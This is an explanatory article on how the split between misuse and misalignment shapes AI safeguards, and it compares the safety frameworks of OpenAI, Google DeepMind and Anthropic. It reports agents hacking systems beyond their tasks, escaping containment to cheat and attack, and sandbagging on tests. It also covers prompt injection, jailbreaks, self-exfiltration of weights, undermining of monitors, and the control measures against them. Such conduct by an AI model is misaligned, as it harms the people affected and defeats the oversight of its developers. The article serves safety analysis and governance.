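# How the misuse-versus-misalignment split shapes AI safeguards, evaluations and regulation

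## What misuse and misalignment mean, and what the label decides

Developers and regulators of advanced AI models commonly sort the worst harms those models could do by where the harm starts. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets a chatbot to write an intrusion tool. Misalignment is when the model pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as a coding assistant breaking into a server nobody told it to touch.

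The same distinction appears in official discussions of AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as warning that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

Companies and legislators currently attach different duties to misuse and misalignment, though some people would drop the distinction. A company worried about hackers will screen its customers, but screening doesn't stop a model from going wrong while working for an honest customer. Reducing one risk may even increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, methods for getting a model to pursue the goals people give it, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that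 reliably does what its user wants will also do what a terrorist wants, unless something else stops it. They think developers can avoid this conflict in principle, though they put much of their hope in good governance rather than in alignment alone.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, means to prevent "severe harm", which for them is harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, but they intend their risk areas to apply to AI in general. There are four:

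- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs the system to do something harmful that the developer did not want. Their example is a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give a confident answer that survives human checking, although it "knows" the answer is wrong.
- Mistakes: a short run of outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know it would. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it had no idea the line needed maintenance.
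- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented it. A gradual handover of political and economic responsibility to AI would belong here.

The areas differ in who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI is, and in a mistake there is no adversary. Shah and colleagues divided the areas this way to group harms that call for similar countermeasures. Sorting by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, would not have done that, because a cyberattack can fall under any of the four areas. They then set aside mistakes and structural risks. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should handle most mistakes, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions that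 no single developer can supply.

The difficult word in the definition of misalignment is "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues explain without any claim about consciousness. They count a model's behaviour as misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the model itself could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the model or its training. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the model can't put it into words. Intrinsic reasons can come from faulty training, such as rewards for the wrong thing, or from flawed beliefs and goals acquired in some other way. An extrinsic reason lies outside the model. For example, if an assistant jokes about death to a user without having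 been told that the user is at a funeral, the joke counts as a mistake.

Misalignment therefore covers much more than scheming machines. It includes an assistant that flatters its users and a loan-approval system with a learned bias against minority applicants.

The definitions also leave a gap and an overlap. Both refer to the developer's intent, so a developer who builds a model to do harm commits neither misuse nor misalignment as written. And if a criminal talks a model into helping him, and the model "knows" that its developer forbade this, the case seems to satisfy both definitions. The overlap disappears if misalignment is defined to cover only what neither the developer nor the user intended. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's plain-language summary, is looser still, because it refers to a system pursuing a goal different from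 "human intentions" without specifying which humans.

Shah and colleagues call the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and give a mixed example, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). For such cases they advise using the countermeasures from both areas, and they leave open whether combined risks also need countermeasures of their own.

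### The International AI Safety Report's grouping

A second influential scheme has three groups instead of four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science of AI risk for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

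Malicious use is close to DeepMind's misuse, but its definition requires only intent to cause harm, whatever the developer's wishes, so it also covers a developer with bad intentions. The larger difference is in the middle group, malfunctions. A malfunction is any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, so the category includes both misalignment and mistakes, regardless of what the model knew. Classifying a harm as a malfunction therefore doesn't show whether a better-informed model would have avoided it.

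Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a model's propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, rather than a type of incident. They say misalignment makes loss of control more likely but isn't enough to cause it. The model must also be able to undermine human control, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Their systemic risks resemble DeepMind's structural risks, but the EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

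### Terms that recur in frameworks and laws

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from causing harm. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have one. Frameworks usually tie safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add more safeguards. Shah and colleagues set this threshold at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools already available.

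Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Researchers can estimate it in trials where volunteers attempt a difficult task with the model's help. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can. Uplift is the relevant measure in misuse cases, because the person already has the motive and the model adds to what they can do. When no person wants the harm, the tendency to cause it has to come from the model, and a threshold based on uplift to a human attacker may not cover it.

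External deployment is the release of a model to customers or the public. Internal deployment is its use inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

### One cyberattack, four ways

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs with little supervision, breaks into a hospital supplier's network and copies its customer records. Different events could lead to the same damage.

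In the simplest version, a criminal tells the agent to steal a particular company's records and uses a jailbreak to make it comply. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. This is misuse because the criminal intended the theft, the developer wanted to prevent it, and the agent followed instructions. It is misuse no matter how much of the work the agent does. Bengio and colleagues cite an intrusion, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attackers had the developer's models do 80–90% of the work and stepped in only at critical decision points.

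The agent might also break in without a criminal asking it to. Suppose an office worker asks it to find out what the supplier charges for surgical gloves. The price list sits behind a login, so the agent breaks in and copies the customer records along with the prices. Dragan and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an assistant asked to book cinema tickets hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already have. Neither the office worker nor the developer intended a break-in, so this is misalignment, provided that the agent "knew", in DeepMind's broad sense, that its developer didn't want this. If a fault on the website had opened the records to every visitor, and the agent could not tell that they were private, copying them would count as a mistake.

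In February 2026 a real attack of this kind still seemed some way off. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, knew of no AI system that had carried out a real cyberattack from start to finish on its own. That changed within months. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks in violation of their instructions.

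An outsider can also plant the instruction. The office worker makes the same innocent request, but one of the web pages the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to break into the supplier's network and send the records elsewhere. This is called prompt injection. The outsider intended the theft, but the office worker and the developer did not. DeepMind's short definition of misuse does not quite cover the outsider, who is not the user and may never have had an account. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection as a deliberate attack by malicious actors, but they discuss it in their section on reliability, under malfunctions.

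Misuse seems the better label for the source of the harm, since a person deliberately used a model to cause it. But the weakness he exploited is the agent's readiness to follow instructions on a web page, and treating the office worker with more suspicion would not fix that. This makes it a hybrid case, in which the harm fits both labels or neither because several people and a model share the intent and the action.

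In the last version, the criminal is back, but his order is vague. He tells the agent to get some customer records that will sell and leaves the rest to it. The agent considers possible targets, chooses the hospital supplier and breaks in. The criminal intended a theft, though not this one in particular, and the developer intended none. Misuse is the natural label, because the criminal asked for a crime of this kind. But if he would have ruled out anything connected with hospitals had the agent checked with him, then nobody intended the choice of victim, and that part of the harm looks like misalignment. Neither DeepMind's definitions nor those in the International AI Safety Report establish how specific an order has to be before the whole result is attributed to the person who gave it. The question was less pressing when attackers still made the critical decisions themselves, as they did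 in the intrusion of November 2025.

### What follows from the label

The label determines whom the developer treats as the adversary. A developer worried about misuse scrutinizes the user, for example with a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a user is and what they do before granting access. The office worker who asked about gloves would rightly pass this check, and the agent would still break in. Only a developer who also regards the model as a possible adversary has a reason to watch what it does for honest customers.

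This distinction determines where the safeguards sit. Safeguards against misuse stand between a person and the model's dangerous abilities. Shah and colleagues list training the model to refuse, restricting access to vetted users, protecting the weights from theft, and using classifiers, which are separate programs that score requests or answers and block or flag the harmful ones. They want one line of defence against misalignment in training and a second between the model and whatever it can access. The second limits the model's permissions, logs its activity and keeps it in closed-off environments, as an employer might do with an employee who isn't fully trusted. Both sets of safeguards include monitoring, which targets users trying to reach a dangerous ability in the case of misuse and the model's own actions in the case of misalignment.

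The label also affects which deployments the safeguards cover. Refusals, classifiers and access limits mostly govern what outsiders can get from a released product, so a company concerned only with misuse has little reason to restrain a model it runs internally, beyond protecting it from thieves and disloyal staff. A misaligned model can do damage as soon as it can act, whether or not outsiders have access. Shah and colleagues therefore see value in monitoring a model even during training, though they warn that training against the monitor's findings could teach the model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. The attacks that Hiscott and colleagues describe began in internal environments, where screening customers would not have helped.

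Finally, the label determines what counts as evidence of safety. Developers increasingly present this evidence as a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. For misuse, Shah and colleagues accept two kinds of safety case. The first is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. The second is that it has the ability, but a red team (testers playing the attacker) has shown how hard it is to get past the safeguards. They concede that nobody yet knows how to use that difficulty to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

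For misalignment, a developer can also argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, but in April 2025 they already expected that this argument might soon stop applying. After that, a developer has to show that supervisors would catch harmful actions in time, that training gave the model the intended goals, or that researchers understand its inner workings well enough to vouch for it. By their own account, the last of these was far out of reach.

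Even the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm is weaker if the model itself may be an adversary. In some of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions. A tester who considers only human attackers may assume that a low score reflects the model's true ability.

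## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sort risks in their safety frameworks

All three companies separate misuse from misalignment in their safety frameworks, though they don't always classify a given risk the same way. They all treat biological weapons as a risk from people misusing a model, but they disagree about automated AI research, where models take over the work of building better models. OpenAI's first response is to protect such a model from theft, Google DeepMind groups the risk with misalignment, and Anthropic wants protection from users, staff and the models themselves. Each company ties its safeguards to its risk categories, so a risk outside those categories usually has no required safeguard.

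### OpenAI: tracked and research categories

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI is working on a replacement. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its upcoming model Astra seemed close to the framework's top level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework from 7 October to 9 November, so version 2 still appears to be current. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws, but this leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

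OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of its two kinds of risk category, the tracked category, is an ability that OpenAI measures for each covered deployment and for which it has set thresholds and safeguards. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

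A research category is an ability that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't meet all of those criteria. For these abilities, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, improve its measurements and publish summaries where feasible, but it doesn't promise safeguards at a fixed threshold.

The research categories are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication and adaptation. All except the weapons category concern a model's own conduct, so much of what people fear from a misaligned model is in the tier with the weaker duties. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a major cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging is performing differently in tests than in real use. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and colluding with monitoring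 models.

Two of these categories can still add to the duties in the tracked ones, though OpenAI lists the added measures only as a "potential response", which is weaker wording than its requirements for tracked categories. If OpenAI finds that a model tends to undermine its safeguards and the model has reached a threshold in a tracked category, the case for those safeguards would have to hold up despite that behaviour. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI mentions a report on misalignment safeguards once a model has reached any tracked threshold.

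OpenAI sets aside the distinction between misuse and misalignment only in its replication category. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". A model that spreads and earns money would count whether a fraudster ordered it to or it acted unprompted. The definition excludes harm that relies on abilities tracked in other categories, so a model that spread by hacking would presumably fall under cybersecurity.

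This broad definition creates few duties, because OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a tracked category later. Version 1 of the framework included replication in a category called Model Autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI split up that category, made self-improvement a tracked category, and made the other parts research categories because it thought their threat models weren't mature enough.

### What OpenAI's thresholds trigger

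Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at Critical creates a new kind of danger with no precedent. The safeguards due at High vary a good deal:

- Biological and chemical: the model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI requires security controls, which protect the model against theft and tampering, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
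- Cybersecurity: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.
- Self-improvement: the model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had received a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI requires security controls only.

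Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High leads directly to misalignment safeguards. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might evade its monitoring or escape its sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Because the High threshold covers only hacking skills, while OpenAI's explanation also includes autonomy, critics and OpenAI disagreed in 2026 about when the misalignment safeguards are required.

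The treatment of self-improvement is harder to justify. OpenAI says self-improvement could challenge human control of AI, yet security controls mainly keep people away from the model. They don't reveal whether a model that writes much of the company's research code is sabotaging that code. OpenAI presents High as an early milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. A model that good at engineering may well reach High in cybersecurity too, and the misalignment safeguards would then apply, but because of its hacking skills rather than its capacity for self-improvement.

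*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which the first version had barely addressed. But the critique called the proposed safeguards concerning or inadequate, and objected that OpenAI had not stated how much assurance they must provide.

In all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity. The announcement discussed safeguards for that level under separate headings for cyber abuse and for alignment and monitoring, but the published framework still contained no Critical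 standard.

### Three claims about users, five about the model

Once a threshold calls for safeguards, OpenAI has to argue that they are good enough. It treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as two separate routes to the same harm and lists different claims for each. Every plausible known route needs at least one claim that holds. Against malicious users there are three:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, because it refuses and jailbreaks don't work.
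- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, automated and human monitors stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access won't use the model to cause severe harm.

Against a misaligned model there are five:

- Lack of autonomous capability: the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- Value alignment: the model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and shows very few signs of deception or scheming.
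- Instruction alignment: the model understands and follows instructions, even vague ones, and the instructions rule out the routes to severe harm.
- Reliable and robust system oversight: people and other AI systems watch the model's actions and prevent harmful ones.
- System architecture: the model lacks the permissions, connections or persistence it would need.

Trust-based access has no real counterpart in the second list. A company can ask a customer for identity papers and a business purpose, but the nearest equivalent for a model is evidence about its values, which is much harder to get. Instruction alignment could also help a criminal, unless someone has given the model instructions that forbid the harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this conflict.

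OpenAI uses "misaligned model" more broadly than the term suggests. In an appendix, it applies its safeguards against misaligned models to any model that causes harm on its own, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary", so prompt injection would fall under them too.

Persuasion was a category in version 1 of OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI dropped it because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI now handles persuasion through product rules, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations. Those measures address people who misuse the product. OpenAI also says it studies the persuasive effects of its models, but no result of that research would trigger a safeguard under the framework.

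The measures OpenAI has announced since August 2026 depend less on these categories. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring, which takes about 20% extra computing power, during reinforcement learning (training by reward) for every model at least as capable as its Sol. OpenAI hadn't used this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated that model's abilities. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring in internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment in external deployment. If the rewritten framework follows that plan, the stage a model has reached may matter more than the list of tracked categories.

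### Google DeepMind: misuse rules stop at the company door

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, contains DeepMind's rules and is organised around the split between misuse and misalignment. One part covers misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The other covers machine-learning research and misalignment together. The other two of DeepMind's four risk areas, mistakes and structural risks, have no part of their own, although Google mentions structural risks as one reason to worry about automated research.

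Google's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. Once a model reaches a level, Google assesses the security mitigations that protect its weights from theft and tampering, and the deployment mitigations, such as refusals, monitoring and user verification, that govern what it does in use.

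In Google's framework, a risk's category determines where deployment mitigations apply. For misuse, Google requires them "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For machine-learning research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. Google's engineers could therefore use a model that had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, but not for machine-learning research or misalignment, to look for flaws in the company's software. The framework would require security measures, but not the deployment mitigations required for external use.

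Google explains this by the kinds of deployment in which each harm could happen. An employee could still misuse a model inside the company, but Google considers its background checks and access restrictions enough for now.

Google's internal rule covers only "high-risk" uses, meaning those that could enable a severe scenario, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research. Routine uses, such as editing a slide deck, are excluded. Timing is another weak point. Google promises a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new model's first external deployment, but the framework sets no equivalent deadline for internal use, and a risky internal use could begin months earlier. Google does run lighter checks on versions of a model during development, so it may notice critical capabilities in time.

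Whether Google classes a risk as misuse or misalignment also changes what it may count in a model's favour. For misuse, it can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release may then add little risk. It doesn't name that factor when it describes how to judge deployment mitigations for misalignment, where it looks at the model's propensities instead. The difference makes sense, because other companies' models don't make Google's any safer to use inside Google.

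### Stealth, research and manipulation at Google

The threshold closest to pure misalignment is the stealth and situational awareness level. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is running in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The level therefore depends on what the model is able to do, regardless of whether it is inclined to do it.

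That second question comes up once the model has reached the level. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk from both external and high-risk internal uses. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. But it can also accept the risk on the ground that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. It can't accept misuse risk on that ground, because a well-behaved model doesn't help much if a determined user can jailbreak it. Accepting the internal risk this way depends on good evidence about the model's propensities, and a model at this level may by definition be able to get around basic oversight.

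Although the level concerns undermining human control, Google puts it in its lower tier, so it doesn't require the safety case that goes with a critical level. Google thinks misalignment risks may begin at this level and become severe only when models can also speed up or take over AI research.

Google DeepMind's framework sets two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than the historical rate. This level is unusual because it depends on something that has already happened. A model reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google may use its own pace of progress as evidence for both levels, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

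Google puts these levels in the same part of its framework as misalignment, but they also address theft. It recommends level 3 on the research institute RAND's security scale for acceleration and level 4 for full automation, because a stolen model could help an attacker build much more powerful ones. The same security measures should also keep a model from secretly copying its own weights out. Google has no separate level for self-replication, and these measures are the closest it comes to a rule on it.

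Manipulation is on the misuse side because Google defines the risk as someone misusing a highly manipulative model in ways that cause large-scale harm. But the threshold depends only on whether the model can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it. A model could use that ability on its users, or on the engineers who supervise it, without anyone asking it to.

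As a result, Google's framework calls for deployment mitigations against manipulation only when Google releases the model. The stealth level might cover a model that talked its own supervisors into relaxing its restrictions, if the model met the rest of that level's definition. Google calls the manipulation level exploratory, says it may change substantially, and recommends only moderate security for it. Google's reasoning is that the harm would develop slowly and society has ways of defending itself.

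### Anthropic's four rows

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since 8 July, has no separate parts for misuse and misalignment. Its core is a table of four thresholds that lists, in separate columns, what Anthropic plans to do at each one and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic does not commit to following its recommendations for all developers, because it fears that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

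This departs from the original policy, in which Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the change to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The new version still commits Anthropic to delay in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. For most purposes, though, the column with the company's own plan shows what a threshold triggers.

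The first two rows cover misuse. One is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The other is for novel weapons, and covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers, access controls, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses) and security controls. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and it wants the industry to withstand even well-resourced attackers.

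The third row covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Unlike the weapons rows, it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. A system is in scope if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has moderate skill at acting autonomously and covertly, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

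In this row, Anthropic itself commits mostly to describing the models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The standard in the industry column is higher and calls for a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to be able to provide that argument but doesn't guarantee it.

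The misalignment row also includes some human wrongdoing. Anthropic counts systems that could commit sabotage if someone directed them to it "either deliberately or inadvertently", so its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses deliberately engineered misalignment in the chapter on misaligned systems. The row therefore covers the case of a person who secretly trains a model to sabotage its developer, even though that person acts with criminal intent.

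### Users, insiders and the model in one threshold

In the fourth row, Anthropic does not choose between misuse and misalignment. The row covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. Its models meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and further acceleration seems likely.

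"Double" here means making as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. If developers had been tripling both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, their effective scale would have grown ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold, because the ninefold gain would happen twice. Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

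A developer whose models cross this threshold should, in Anthropic's view, be able to argue three things:

- No user or team, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the product or by stealing the weights.
- Malicious insiders with the highest access can't use the models for catastrophic harm either. The restrictions should extend to the chief executive.
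- The models have no dangerous goals from their training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Passing one of these tests doesn't excuse a developer from the others. Anthropic reasons that once AI research accelerates enough, all the other threats could follow very quickly. It adds that models might by then be producing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so assessors should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

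Under the previous edition of Anthropic's policy, the company had to make a case about misalignment risks when a model crossed the main AI research threshold, as Anthropic (2026) explained in February. In May 2025 it had relaxed its security standard for insiders, partly because it thought the danger at that threshold was sabotage by AI systems, which generally didn't depend on theft. The policy now also calls for protection against spies when a model has the same kind of ability.

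Anthropic's own plan for the row is less demanding than the three arguments. It includes ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, externally reviewed Risk Reports, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious conduct by insiders, including Anthropic's models. But Anthropic does not promise to restrict what the chief executive can do. It also aims to find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounties do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this in October 2026, in a comparison limited to its biological weapons classifiers.

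*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. The independent evaluator METR had already questioned Anthropic's earlier assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

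It is unclear what the November decision triggers. Anthropic must obtain an external review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. But the decision concerned the company's pace and its future models, and did not identify any existing model as having crossed that threshold. Read strictly, this could mean that no current model is highly capable in Anthropic's sense. In the plan shown in the table, Anthropic promises external review in any case.

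METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Outsiders can therefore learn what METR thinks about the threshold but cannot check most of its reasons.

Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, manipulation or self-replication. For concerns outside the table, Anthropic refers generally to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and it may discuss additional threats in a Risk Report. The first version of the framework, in 2023, included a threshold for self-replication. A year later Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint, which would prompt more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered required ASL-3 protections.

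### Where the three frameworks diverge

Google and Anthropic single out nearly the same risks from internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models, but a model in purely internal use must be included only if it could pose markedly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Greater biological weapons capability alone would not require its inclusion. OpenAI instead bases its safeguards against internal misalignment on a model's cyber ability.

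Suppose many office workers' agents broke into suppliers' networks at once while looking up the price of gloves, and caused severe harm. OpenAI's cyber threshold requires misuse safeguards for the released product and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Neither fits this case well, because the workers are honest and are customers rather than OpenAI staff, although OpenAI's general procedure has staff consider both routes to harm for each deployment. Google's cyber level covers help to attackers, and the agents' own initiative would matter only once the model had reached the stealth level or one of the research levels. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and its misalignment row covers only sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

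The table compares the five risks. For OpenAI, it lists the duties that apply at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI must stop development until a suitable standard exists.

| Risk | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tracked category. Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment. | Misuse. Security for the weights; deployment mitigations for external deployment only, with a safety case at the critical level. | Two rows, for known and novel weapons. ASL-3 protections or stronger. |
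| Cyberattack | Tracked category. Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. | Misuse. Security for the weights; deployment mitigations and a safety case for external deployment only. | No row and no threshold. |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025. Product rules and investigations of misuse. | Misuse, with an exploratory critical level. Same scope as cyberattack. | No row and no threshold. |
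| Automated AI research | Tracked category, as self-improvement. Security controls only. | Filed with misalignment. Stronger security; deployment mitigations and a safety case for external and high-risk internal deployment. | Own row. Security research, internal logging, alignment assessments, red-teaming and reviewed Risk Reports; the industry column asks for protection from users, insiders and models. |
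| Self-replication | Research category, whether or not a person gave the order. No fixed safeguards; possible promotion to a tracked category. | No level of its own. Security measures also guard against a model that copies out its own weights. | No row. A threshold in 2023, a checkpoint from 2024. |

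## Safeguards against misuse: refusals, classifiers, access limits and identity checks

Suppose a man who hopes to start an epidemic asks a chatbot how to change a virus so that the immune system no longer recognises it. If the model has crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons, several safeguards are meant to keep him from getting a useful answer. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and separate classifiers scan his request and the reply. Staff and software monitor his account. The developer may reserve its most capable biology model for people it has vetted, and it secures the weights so that he can't steal them and run the model himself. Developers combine these safeguards because each works against a particular kind of attacker and none stops every kind.

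A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, explains why this falls short. Vaccine researchers need much of the same material, and a model can sometimes work out the missing parts from harmless chemistry and biology. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or through further training. Companies therefore rely more on safeguards around a model that could answer the man's question.

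### Training the model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should turn down and rewarding it for declining them. Clifford reports in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, that OpenAI cut that model's rule-breaking answers by 82%. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing the model, but users jailbroke it within 24 hours of its release.

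Refusal training works best against someone who asks openly. The man with the virus could claim to work on vaccines, or split his question into smaller ones that any biology student might ask. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) traces this weakness to the model getting its information about the user from the text the user types, all of which an attacker can make up.

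### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it protects. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its own classifiers.

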